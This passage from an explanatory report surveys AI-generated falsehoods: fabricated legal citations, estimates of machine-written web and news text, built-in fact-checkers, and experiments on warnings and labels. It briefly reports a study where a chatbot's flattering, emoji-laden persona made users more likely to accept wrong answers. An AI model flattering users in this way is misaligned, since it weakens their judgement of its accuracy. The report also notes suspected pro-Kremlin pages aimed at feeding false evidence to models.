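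Courts have responded mostly by punishing lawyers and writing new rules. A federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from a case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of his opponents' costs after finding false citations in three filings, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. A Delaware federal court imposed $3,000 sanctions on two lawyers. A third lawyer, who was supposed to provide a second check, accepted responsibility for the brief but escaped a fine because he had received it at the last minute and had little time to review it, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

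The R Street Institute counts 38 American states where bar associations or courts have issued rules or guidance on lawyers' use of AI. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new state rule requiring filings to confirm that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. Lawyers who use specialist products still need to check their citations. The same article cites research in which leading legal research tools hallucinated between 17 and 33 per cent of the time, even though they look up documents before they answer.

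### Why the cases give no rate

More people now use AI to write court filings, so the growth from 87 cases to 1,545 in just over a year does not show that filings became eighteen times less reliable. The Executive Brief's *AI is supercharging self-filed lawsuits, and courts are scrambling* describes a study of 1,600 court documents in which detection software flagged 1 per cent as containing AI writing in 2023 and 18 per cent in 2026. One judge interviewed for the article said she also saw better-drafted arguments as a result. Lawyers and judges have also learned what to look for, and Charlotin has had more time and publicity to help him find cases.

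The count also depends on which cases qualify. According to Bot Mutiny, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 affected cases in published judgments from England and Wales in 2026. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had reached 100 by October, but it covers the whole United Kingdom and includes suspected cases. Neither source gives the total number of filings that used AI, which is needed to calculate how often such filings contain inventions.

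Somebody eventually caught all of these failures. If opponents and judges notice half of all invented citations, there is one undetected citation for every known one, and if they notice one in ten, there are nine. The true share is unknown, and many trial court decisions never reach a searchable database. Courts probably catch more than most institutions because each side has a strong incentive to find mistakes in the other's filings, although people who represent themselves may not know how to look for them. Consultants' reports, magazine articles and emails seldom have readers with that incentive, so a lack of known cases elsewhere would be weak evidence that people there check more carefully.

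## How much machine-written text circulates, and how much of it is false

By August 2026, about a quarter of the pages on the open web contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share of that text that is false is far less certain. The most direct evidence comes from American newspapers, where researchers found at least one false or invented claim in 41 of 100 apparently machine-written articles and in 5 of 100 apparently human ones. But people still write most newspaper articles, so they probably wrote more of the articles that contain such claims.

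### A quarter of the open web

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million web pages dating from January 2019 to August 2026, each with at least 500 characters of text (about 80 English words). The pages came from Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly copies a large part of the web. The researchers used software to detect machine writing and corrected the results for the software's errors. They estimate that 24 per cent of such pages contained machine-written or machine-edited text in August 2026, with a plausible range of 22.9 to 24.4 per cent. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

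| Pages in August 2026 | Share with machine-written or machine-edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com addresses | 29.5% |
| .org addresses | 14.6% |
| .edu addresses | 6.1% |
| .gov addresses | 5.8% |
| Most central websites | 11.6% |
| Least central websites | 27.5% |

A website is central in this sense if many other well-connected websites link to it. The most central group includes the Internet Archive, the European Union and the *Financial Times*. The least central websites belong mostly to small businesses, local organisations and private individuals, such as a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. The two least central of the six groups hold 70 per cent of the pages and account for 79 per cent of the increase since December 2021.

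People therefore probably read less machine-written text than the 24 per cent figure suggests. Somebody who clicked on links at random would spend about 30 per cent of the time on the most central websites, although these held only 4 per cent of the pages over the whole period. Weighting each group of websites by that person's time instead of by its number of pages gives a machine-written share of between 16 and 21 per cent. This is a rough calculation, and nobody browses at random. Most people arrive through a search engine, an app or a social media feed, and Common Crawl cannot reach many of the big social platforms.

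Even an accurate count of pages therefore cannot test the argument from demand, because it doesn't measure how many people read them. The dog-walking service's page, for example, may have had six visitors that month.

### New pages and old ones

Other estimates differ considerably, partly because they measure different things. Dolezal and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 35 per cent of new English-language pages archived by mid-2025 were machine-written. If the growth that Visokay and colleagues found was steady, about 21 per cent of all English-only pages were machine-written at that time. The second figure should be lower because it includes all the text still online that people wrote before ChatGPT.

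The marketing firm Graphite also looked at new English-language articles. According to Visokay and colleagues, it found that the machine-written share rose steeply, then stayed roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026. This seems to contradict their own finding that growth sped up after January 2025, but both can be true. Suppose a website has 1,000 human-written pages and adds 100 a year. Machines write 10 of the new pages in the first year, 30 in the second, and 50 in both the third and the fourth. The machine-written share of new pages is stable over the last two years, yet the site gains machine-written pages faster in those years than in the first two.

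| Year | Machine-written share of new pages | Machine-written share of all pages | Rise during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.9% | 0.9 points |
| 2 | 30% | 3.3% | 2.4 points |
| 3 | 50% | 6.9% | 3.6 points |
| 4 | 50% | 10.0% | 3.1 points |

In the fourth year, the machine-written share of new pages has stopped rising, but the total still grows more than three times as fast as in the first year. If Graphite's plateau holds for other kinds of pages, growth in the total should eventually slow.

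The Pew Research Center did estimate the share among all English-language pages, also using Common Crawl. But it reported how many pages one detector flagged without correcting for the detector's errors, and such errors can be large.

### Newspapers

In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran 186,507 online articles from 1,528 newspapers, published between June and September 2025, through Pangram, a commercial detector. Pangram labelled 5.2 per cent of them machine-written and another 3.9 per cent a mixture of human and machine writing, or 9.1 per cent in total. Newspapers might use less machine-written text than the average website because they have editors and a reputation to protect.

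The share of articles flagged for AI use was 1.7 per cent at newspapers with a print circulation above 100,000 and 9.3 per cent at smaller ones. Among the smaller ones, the average per newspaper was 8.5 per cent, but half were below 3 per cent, so a minority of heavy users accounts for much of the total. One outlet published only machine-written articles, under the names of invented reporters.

At the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, Pangram flagged 4.6 per cent of opinion pieces for AI use, but only 0.7 per cent of other articles. Guest contributors, including politicians and chief executives, used AI much more than the newspapers' regular columnists. This complicates the prediction that readers will fall back on names they know, because a famous name on an opinion piece still shows who is responsible for it but is becoming weaker evidence of who wrote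 it.

Readers could seldom find out whether an article had used AI. The researchers examined 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and only 7 disclosed any use of AI. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, 12 had one that allowed it, and 2 had one that banned it. Even the reporter may not know. Among apparently human-written articles with a quotation long enough to test, about 3 per cent contained a quotation that looked machine-written, presumably because the person quoted had used a chatbot to prepare a statement.

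### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

All these figures depend on software that misses some machine-written texts and wrongly flags some human ones. Its sensitivity is the share of machine-written texts it flags, and its specificity is the share of human texts it does not flag. The share of all texts it flags therefore includes both correct flags and false alarms.

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

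Rearranging this gives the true share.

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector flags 9.1 per cent of newspaper articles as machine-written and has a sensitivity of 95 per cent. If its specificity is 99 per cent, the true share is 8.6 per cent. If its specificity is 95 per cent, the true share is 4.6 per cent, because slightly more than half the flags are false alarms. If its specificity is 90.9 per cent, false alarms would account for every flag, and the newspapers might not have used AI.

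Pangram appears to be much better than that. When Russell and colleagues tested it on 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, when hardly anyone could have used ChatGPT, it flagged 5 of them, or 0.1 per cent. At that false-alarm rate and the same 95 per cent sensitivity, the true share would be 9.5 per cent, slightly more than the detector flagged. Employees of Pangram Labs, which sells the detector, helped write the paper, but this test is hard to dispute. Its main weakness is that the opinion pieces came from three national newspapers, while most of the flagged articles came from local ones. A second commercial detector, GPTZero, agreed with Pangram on 98 per cent of a sample of apparently human articles and on 78 per cent of apparently machine-written ones.

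A detector that works well on one collection of texts may not work well on another. Visokay and colleagues used a free model from the same company as their main detector, and set it to flag 1 per cent of the human-written texts in a test collection. They then ran it on web pages from before 2022, which should contain almost no machine-written text. It flagged 4.5 per cent of the English-only pages and 28.5 per cent of the pages that mixed English with another language. The false alarms clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page templates caused them. A researcher who trusted the 1 per cent figure would have wrongly concluded that more than a quarter of the bilingual pages were machine-written.

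The detector also recognised only about 72 per cent of the machine-written English texts in independent test collections, and 36 per cent of those in other languages. According to the figures for English-only pages, it flags too many pages when the true share is below about 14 per cent and too few when the true share is higher. Uncorrected figures from such a detector would therefore overstate how much of the web was machine-written in the early years and understate how much is now.

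Visokay and colleagues estimated the detector's error rates separately for different kinds of page, which makes their result more credible than a raw count. They also ran a second detector on the English pages. But on web pages the second detector was barely better than guessing, which made the denominator of the correction formula close to zero, so their estimate depends mostly on the first detector. Pages from the same website also tend to resemble each other, so the real range of uncertainty is probably wider than 22.9 to 24.4 per cent.

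A corrected estimate of the share of machine-written text describes a large group of texts and cannot show who wrote any one of them. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI.

### Long comments on Reddit

Social media posts are harder to measure because most are too short for a detector. For *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) collected 38 million comments posted between 2022 and 2024 in 51 large Reddit communities. They kept only the 9 million with at least 250 tokens, or very roughly 190 words. They counted a comment as machine-written only if the detector put the probability of that at 99 per cent or more.

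By this strict standard, machine-written comments were rare overall. The highest monthly share was 8.5 per cent, in a community for teenagers in February 2023. A community for science questions reached 6.3 per cent that July, but the politics community never exceeded 1.3 per cent. Communities about suicide and mental health had very few such comments. La Cava and colleagues suggest that people who want to argue for their own views have less use for a chatbot than people who want to answer a question.

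The strict standard probably makes these figures too low, since it misses any machine-written comment that scores below 99 per cent. It can still produce false alarms, because 99 per cent is the detector's own score, and the share of human comments that reach it could be higher or lower than 1 per cent. The researchers describe the share in the teenagers' community as high throughout the period. If that includes the months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the detector probably flagged some comments because of how teenagers write.

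Readers gave machine-written comments about as many votes as human ones, and in a few cases more. This fits the experiments in which people seldom thought of AI unless somebody mentioned it. But votes measure whether readers liked a comment, and readers may like a comment they don't believe. The study also ends in 2024, and it excludes the short comments that make up three-quarters of the total.

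### Errors in machine-written articles

None of these figures measures how much of the text is false. The rabbit breeder may have asked a chatbot to improve an accurate description of her rabbits, and her page would still count towards the 24 per cent.

Russell and colleagues checked facts in 100 articles that Pangram had labelled machine-written and 100 that it had labelled human-written. They found at least one hallucinated claim in 41 of the first group and 5 of the second. One article stated that 52 per cent of American women were on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, when the figure was 19 per cent. Another quoted remarks from a Board of Commissioners meeting that did not appear in the transcript. A third, which celebrated the history of the newspaper that printed it, stated that the paper came out five days a week, when it comes out twice a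 week.

The last example shows how little checking some of these articles received, since anyone in the office could have corrected it. Poor checking may also explain part of the gap between 41 and 5 per cent. Newspapers with few staff may use AI more and check less, in which case their human-written articles would also contain more errors than average. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would have to compare articles on similar subjects from the same newspapers.

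Even if AI accounts for the whole gap in error rates, humans may still write most of the faulty articles. Out of 1,000 articles in the newspaper sample, about 52 would be fully machine-written, 909 human-written and 39 mixed. The fact check did not cover the mixed articles. At the error rates above, 21 of the machine-written articles and 45 of the human-written ones would contain a false claim. The figure of 45 is uncertain because it is based on only five faulty articles. The true error rate for human-written articles could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 11 per cent. At 2 per cent, the two groups would contain about the same number of faulty articles.

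Readers who want to avoid errors would still benefit from taking more care with machine-written articles, if they could identify them. But the sample gives them little reason to distrust newspapers in general because of AI. Machine-written articles would add about two faulty articles per 100, and some of those might have contained errors even if a person had written them.

The 41 per cent cannot be used to estimate how much of the whole web contains machine-made falsehoods, because the web estimate includes pages that a model only edited, whereas the fact check covered articles that Pangram considered fully machine-written. A news report also contains many more names, dates and figures that a model can get wrong than a page about dog-walking does. The lower error rates in the EBU's audit of chatbots are consistent with the 41 per cent, because the EBU counted only errors that could materially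 mislead a reader.

### What fact-checkers find

Fact-checking organisations see a different sample because they look for claims that are already spreading and may be false. Full Fact, a British charity, suspected AI use in four of the fact checks it published in November 2024 and in at least 27 in October 2025 (Full Fact, *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025*, 2025). The charity presented this as an impression rather than a rigorous measurement. By October 2026, false AI-generated content made up nearly a quarter of everything it checked (Full Fact, *What's the harm?*, 2026).

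This is good evidence that people who make or spread false content now use AI routinely, but it does not show how likely AI content is to be false. Suppose a platform carries 10,000 posts, 400 of them false, and AI produced 100 of the false ones. A fact-checker who found all 400 would report that a quarter of false posts came from AI, whatever the total number of AI posts. If AI produced 2,500 of the 10,000 posts, then 4 per cent of AI posts are false, the same as for human posts. If AI produced only 500, then 20 per cent of AI posts are false, compared with about 3 per cent of human ones.

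Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a report with the University of Westminster, covers 112 items that circulated between January 2025 and March 2026, including videos, fake audio, manipulated images and false statements by chatbots. The researchers judged 94 of them (84 per cent) substantively false or misleading and the other 18 only narrowly inaccurate. They had chosen all 112 as examples of misinformation, so the 84 per cent measures how serious the inaccuracies were in the selected items, not the share of AI content that is false.

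They also rated each item's potential to cause harm, using a model from an earlier four-year research project. They judged that 46 items could cause or contribute to substantive harm, such as financial loss through a scam, damage to health or violent unrest. The other 66 had little or no such potential, so a thoroughly misleading fake can still be fairly harmless. The ratings cover only potential harm, and the most common kind was an effect on a large part of society, such as a change in political attitudes, which is among the hardest to demonstrate. The items had tens of millions of views in Britain, but view counts do not show whether anybody believed what they saw.

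Full Fact concludes that more people in Britain now encounter AI-made misinformation than ever before. This is very likely true because the technology is so recent, but a collection of 112 items from a single period cannot show an increase. The report describes the collection as a snapshot that does not cover everything in circulation.

Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, studied a much larger collection, 91,452 misleading posts on X that users had flagged through Community Notes. They found that misleading posts made with AI were more often about entertainment than other misleading posts were. The collection is well suited to comparing kinds of misleading posts, but it contains no accurate posts, so it is no better than Full Fact's files for estimating how often AI content is false.

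Such collections may also miss much of the fluent false text in circulation. A distorted hand or a garbled sign can lead a fact-checker to record a fake video as AI-generated. A chatbot's false paragraph looks much like one written by a person, so fact-checkers may debunk it without suspecting AI involvement. They may never see it if the chatbot gave it to one person in a private conversation.

According to another Full Fact report, described in Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026), the misleading use of genuine information is more common than outright fabrication. For example, someone can put a new caption on an old photograph without using a language model, and software that looks for machine-written text would not flag it.

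## Fact checks built into AI assistants

Fact-checking organisations usually find a false claim after people have read it. The developer of an AI assistant can act earlier, by having software look up evidence before the model writes or test the answer before the user sees it. These checks usually reduce errors, but they miss many, and some replace a correct statement with a false one. People also rarely open the sources an assistant offers, so they often won't notice the errors that the software misses.

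### Twenty claims in one answer

Suppose an answer contains 20 independent claims, each 95 per cent likely to be right. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36 per cent. If a checker corrects 80 per cent of the errors without adding any, each claim is 99 per cent likely to be right, and the chance that all 20 are right rises to about 82 per cent.

The assumed error rate is realistic for at least one model. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, found that 94.5 per cent of the claims in GPT-4o's 100-word biographies were right. Errors hardly clustered, so it is also reasonable to treat the claims as independent. In 500-word biographies, accuracy fell to 90.5 per cent, mainly because the model ran out of facts it could state reliably and added less certain ones. At that rate, 20 claims would all be right only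 14 per cent of the time.

The assumption that the checker adds no errors is less realistic. If the checker also makes one in every 100 correct claims false, the chance of a fully correct answer drops from 82 to 67 per cent.

### Looking things up before answering

In retrieval, software turns the user's question into search queries and gives the model passages from the results along with the question. The model then writes its answer and usually attaches links. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how four assistants do this, using more than 171,000 conversations donated by 613 people. They also sent the same 1,000 prompts to a model from each assistant's company. When a model chose to search, they compared its answers with and without the search, using another language model to score their accuracy out of 5.

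| Model | Prompts it searched for | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 140 | 2.81 | 3.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.41 | 3.29 |
| Grok 4.3 | 766 | 3.30 | 3.81 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 584 | 2.50 | 3.13 |

Searching made three of the four models more accurate. Claude's slight fall may not mean much, because the automatic scores came within one point of human ratings only 67 to 77 per cent of the time. Readers also can't use the table to rank the models, since each one searched for different prompts. Searching also takes extra work. In the donated conversations, the assistants ran an average of 1.8 to 4.6 queries per prompt and collected 14 to 43 pages.

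The page linked after a sentence may not support it. Amani and colleagues split answers into single claims and found that the links placed directly after claims supported only 30 to 46 per cent of them. Other claims had support elsewhere, sometimes on a page the assistant had found but not cited, so a reader may have to search several pages for the evidence. At least 15 per cent of claims had no support on any page the assistant had found, and these also had the lowest accuracy scores. Only 1 or 2 per cent of the links were invented.

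How often an assistant gives links is a poor guide to its accuracy. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, GPT-5 gave links in 97.8 per cent of its answers and Gemini 3 Pro in 84.7 per cent, but Gemini was right more often.

### Checking each claim

Developers can also add software that checks an answer after the model has written it. The software splits the answer into single claims, searches for evidence on each and judges whether the evidence supports the claim. A model then rewrites the unsupported claims.

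Researchers first built fact-checking software to measure how accurate language models were. FActScore, from 2023, compared each claim with a single Wikipedia page. SAFE, from 2024, ran up to five Google searches per claim. Zhao and colleagues built a third system, BAFE, which tries Wikipedia first and runs one Google search if that fails. To compare the three, they had people with full internet access judge 786 claims from biographies.

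| System | Agreement with human judges | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70% | $0.02 | 40 seconds |
| SAFE | 84% | $0.49 | 29 minutes |
| BAFE | 89% | $0.07 | 7 minutes |

FActScore often rejected true claims because they were missing from the one Wikipedia page it checked. For example, a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty correctly said that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, but Flaherty's page doesn't mention this. SAFE would take less than half an hour if it checked many claims at the same time, but few people would wait even seven minutes for a chatbot's answer.

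Newer systems are faster. *VeriFastScore* (2025) reduced the average checking time to 23 seconds, from 104 seconds with an earlier system. A developer could also show the answer immediately and correct it later, but some users would leave before seeing the correction.

Splitting an answer into claims can itself cause mistakes. A fact-checker cannot verify "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", for example, if only the previous sentence named the film. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps simple sentences whole and examines the parts separately only when a sentence is complicated. *MedSNIP* (2026) keeps medical claims together when they depend on each other. Grouping claims this way gave more accurate verdicts than checking single claims that experts had separated, but it cost 19 per cent more when GPT-5.4 did the grouping.

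Accuracy scores can make fact checkers seem more reliable than they are. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hallucination to Truth* that common measures mislead when one kind of claim is much rarer than the other, as false claims are in most answers. The system in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reached a balanced accuracy of 71 per cent, the average of its success rates on true and false claims. If a checker judges 71 per cent of each kind correctly, and an answer has 19 true claims and one false one, the checker will probably catch the false claim but will also reject five or six true ones.

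### What a checker misses and breaks

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) examined these mistakes in detail in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about heart disease from memory. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, compared each claim with passages from European medical guidelines, and GPT-5.4 rewrote the rejected claims, in up to three rounds. The researchers tested four ways of searching the guidelines three times each, producing 1,920 checked answers.

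They then reviewed all 606 claims that the checker had rejected on its first pass. Only 284 were real errors. Another 235 agreed with the guidelines, and the checker had rejected them by mistake. The remaining 87 followed another source or a different edition of the guidelines.

Many of these rejections concerned the same claim in different runs. Counting each claim once, there were 59 real errors, and the system cleanly corrected 38 of them (64 per cent). But the checker also wrongly rejected 75 correct claims, and rewriting made 15 of them wrong. The corrections had introduced 35 per cent of the real errors that the checker still flagged in the final answers.

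Masimov and colleagues report that only 1.7 per cent of the final answers contained a genuine error. This figure is too low because it leaves out errors that the checker accepted. A doctor who reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the checker's verdicts found that five were wrong. All five were small deviations, such as a threshold of 175 heartbeats per minute instead of the guideline's 170. After adjusting for how they had chosen the 100 claims, the researchers estimated that the checker had accepted about 452 wrong claims in total.

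If so, it caught 284 errors and missed 452, a detection rate of 39 per cent. The estimate of missed errors is very uncertain, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23 to 75 per cent. If the system detects 39 per cent of errors and cleanly corrects 64 per cent of those, it would repair about a quarter of all errors. In the example with 20 claims, that would raise the chance of a fully correct answer from 36 to 47 per cent, well short of 82 per cent, without counting the errors the system adds.

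A single run of the check found 36 to 41 per cent of the 59 known errors, and three runs together found 71 to 80 per cent. Repeating the check is affordable, at less than 2 cents per checked answer, but it produces more false alarms.

A stronger checker would help only partly. When GPT-5.4 judged the same rejected claims using the same passages, it rejected 82 per cent of the real errors, even though it had written them itself. But it also rejected 48 per cent of the correct claims that the cheaper model had wrongly rejected. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) warns that a model checking its own work may repeat the reasoning that led to the error. GPT-5.4's success with its own errors suggests that this is less of a problem when the model has outside evidence.

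### Asking the same question again

A different kind of check needs no outside evidence. The software asks the model the same question several times and measures how much the answers differ in meaning. This measure is called semantic entropy. The software first groups answers that mean the same thing, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer, and then calculates

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Suppose a model answers ten times whether apples keep bread fresh. Five answers are that they do, three that they make no difference and two that they make it go mouldy faster. H is then about 1.5. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 3.3 if all ten differed. The developer chooses a limit above which the assistant searches the web, adds a warning or declines to answer.

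Comparing repeated answers works best for arbitrary facts, such as the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, because a model that is guessing is likely to give a different answer each time. It works worse when a model makes the same mistake every time, since agreement between repeated answers "supplies no independent witness" (Huang, 2026, *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*). A model that wrongly chose Einstein in Hu's test, for example, might well choose him again.

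*OSCAR* (2026) gives some idea of how common such consistent errors are. Using a related measure on LLaDA-8B, a small language model, it found no disagreement between runs for 9 to 20 per cent of hallucinations, depending on the test. The share may differ for larger models. Generating ten answers also takes about ten times as much computing as generating one, and comparing them adds to that, though the software can generate them simultaneously to save time.

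### Teaching a model to decline

Training a model to decline to answer when it is uncertain adds almost no cost or delay in use. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini correctly answered 46 per cent of the questions it attempted, compared with 24 per cent for the older o4-mini, which rarely declined to answer.

Kalai and colleagues suggest changing how tests are scored so that they no longer reward guessing. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence the developer wants the model to have before it answers. If t is 75 per cent, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 60 per cent sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, so it would score better by saying "I don't know". At 80 per cent, it would gain 0.2 points on average by answering. This scoring only works if the model's confidence matches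 how often it is right.

A model can also withhold part of an answer. Huang describes methods that score each claim and drop the least certain ones or make them less specific, for instance by replacing "in 1931" with "in the 1930s". Developers use example questions to set how cautious the software is, so its error rate may be higher on other kinds of question. Very cautious software may produce answers that are accurate but too vague to be useful.

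Companies have a commercial reason to limit how often their chatbots decline to answer, and the chatbots in NewsGuard's tests had stopped declining by August 2025.

### When the evidence is false, missing or beside the point

A fact checker that relies on web pages can be no more reliable than those pages. Huang cites research in which models readily accepted a coherent false account when it was the only outside source they had. Repetition makes this worse because ten copies of one article can look like ten independent confirmations.

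The Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites, may be taking advantage of this. It publishes enormous numbers of articles that few people read, and researchers suspect that they are partly intended for search engines and language models. These articles may be almost the only coverage of an obscure rumour, whereas a well-covered subject also has thousands of accurate articles. Amani and colleagues found that the search tools behind the four assistants returned only about 5 to 14 pages per query, so a few false pages could make up most of the evidence.

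Labeling the sources of a model's information is not enough to prevent false answers. In one experiment that Huang describes, labels separating web passages from the model's own memory raised accuracy by 2.1 percentage points on one set of questions and lowered it by 0.7 points on another. Such labels also don't show whether a source is honest.

Recent events are hard to check because there may be no page about them. BAFE counts a claim as false if neither Wikipedia nor Google supports it, so it would reject a true account of a flood that nobody has reported yet. *ElementCheck* has a separate verdict for claims without enough evidence, which is more accurate but doesn't tell the reader whether the claim is true.

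Evidence can also go out of date. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked people which country has the most forest per person. The correct answer was Suriname during the experiment, but the sources later listed Guyana instead. After that change, a checker using an old page would have accepted Suriname and rejected the correct answer, Guyana.

A text can also mislead without containing a false claim. Suppose an article mentions that a town built a phone mast in 2015 and that cancer diagnoses there rose by 12 per cent over the next ten years. If both statements are true, a checker that takes them separately will pass them, even though an ageing population may explain the whole rise. Keeping the sentences together, as *MedSNIP* does with medical claims, would help if the article stated that the mast caused the cancer, but if it only implied this, there would be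 no claim to check. In Costello's experiments, GPT-4o still promoted conspiracy theories fairly effectively when it had to use accurate statements.

### Whether people open the sources

AI answers often link to sources so that users can check them, but people rarely click on the links. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked on one of its cited sources in about 1 per cent of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of those visits, compared with 15 per cent when there was no summary. The researchers counted only the first three sources in each summary, and they collected the result pages in April, so some summaries may have differed from those people saw. However, these errors would have to be very large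 for clicking to be common.

Many of those people probably had no reason to doubt the summary, or only wanted to know a shop's opening hours. But clicking was also uncommon in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), which asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine assistants. The students paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, but clicked them only about 12 per cent of the time and held the pointer over them about 22 per cent of the time. They were still mostly satisfied with the answers.

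People sometimes check answers by other means. Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six difficult questions and a chatbot that answered three of them correctly. A browser extension recorded which pages they visited. For every question, 82 people visited at least one page that was not an AI tool, while 63 never visited one. The chatbot's own links accounted for only 1 per cent of these pages, so counting clicks on links can greatly understate how much people check. The experiment itself may overstate checking, because each question came with a web search button and a small payment.

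Whether people checked depended much more on the person than on the answer. Those who trusted chatbots checked less, and people were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong. Visiting more web pages did not make people more accurate, but consulting another AI tool did. This was partly because the researchers had designed the questions around wrong answers that were common in search results, so a quick search could easily have confirmed the chatbot's mistake.

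*The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust* (Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem, 2026) cites earlier research in which people who clicked on a chatbot's sources were better at deciding when to rely on it. The people who click may already be more careful, so getting others to click might help less.

### A friendly chatbot and a button for checking

An assistant's tone can also make people less critical. In Yazan's study, half the participants used a chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!" and added emojis. When its answer was wrong, they were more likely to agree with it than participants who got the same answer from a neutral chatbot.

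In *Chat but Verify*, a 2026 paper in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication*, Liao and Sundar tested both the problem and a possible remedy. They told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one prompt from a list and received false information. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy, according to McVerry (2026) in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*.

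Liao and Sundar randomly varied how conversational the assistant was, with a low and a high version. They also varied what it offered for checking the answer:

- nothing
- a small icon warning that the information might be wrong
- a button that people had to click before they could continue
- a button that they could click if they wanted to

The buttons let people see whether evidence supported the answer. This gave eight groups of about 60 people each.

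People found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar argue that a conversational style keeps people from thinking of the assistant as a mechanical program that cannot make subjective judgments. This explanation is less certain than the effect, because in an earlier conference abstract about an experiment with the same design and number of participants, they instead attributed the effect to a feeling that somebody was present.

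The warning icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to check a false health claim. When clicking was optional, nearly half did so, far more than the 1 per cent who clicked on a source in Google's summaries, perhaps because the button was easier to use and people knew they were testing a product.

All the answers in the experiment were false, so any loss of trust counted as an improvement. The experiment could not show whether the button also made people doubt correct answers. A button connected to a real checker would make such doubt worse, because the checker would sometimes reject a correct answer. In Masimov's test, more than a third of the rejected claims agreed with the guidelines, and a user would have had no easy way to tell which ones.

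## Experiments on labels, warnings and fact checks shown to readers

A notice beside a text can make readers less likely to believe a falsehood, but some notices also make them less likely to believe true statements. In experiments, reminders that AI makes mistakes have sometimes helped and sometimes made no difference. Labels that identify a text as AI-generated slightly lower belief in it, whether or not it is true. Fact checks by people have clearly improved readers' ability to tell true from false, while error-prone fact checks by ChatGPT have not.

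### Warnings before a false claim

The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific consortium based in Switzerland, combined experiments on AI-generated misinformation in a 2026 meta-analysis. It covers 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants, according to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*. The most consistently effective measure was an advance warning, or prebunking, which gives people corrective information before they see a false claim. *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* (Valenzuela and Herasimenka, 2026) describes warnings that briefly explain how AI systems generate content, remind people that these systems make errors, or prompt them to think about accuracy. Both researchers work with the panel.

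The warnings were only a few sentences long but had a worthwhile effect, lowering the credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a warning would move an average reader's belief in a falsehood from the 50th percentile of unwarned readers to about the 43rd at the low end of that range, or the 33rd at the high end.

But both summaries report the effect on misinformation and not on true statements, a way of scoring that Guay and colleagues warned against. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence that warnings reduce belief in falsehoods, but weak evidence that they help readers tell true statements from false ones.

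Labels on AI-generated content reduced its credibility modestly on average, but their effects varied so much that the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE) advises against relying on them alone. The panel was more confident in 2023, when its *Strategies for Improving the Global Information Environment* analysed 43 experiments and found growing scientific consensus in favour of both labels and corrective information. That analysis covered misinformation in general, so the change may mean only that AI-generated content is harder to label well.

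The panel also found that newer studies report higher credibility for AI-generated text, while people have become more sceptical of deepfakes. Valenzuela and Herasimenka write that people now often find false machine-written text more believable than truthful information. But in a survey by Stefkovics and Gere, Europeans believed AI-written falsehoods much less than true items. Studies from different years also differ in their topics, participants and questions, so better models may explain only part of the rise in reported credibility.

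### A reminder that chatbots make mistakes

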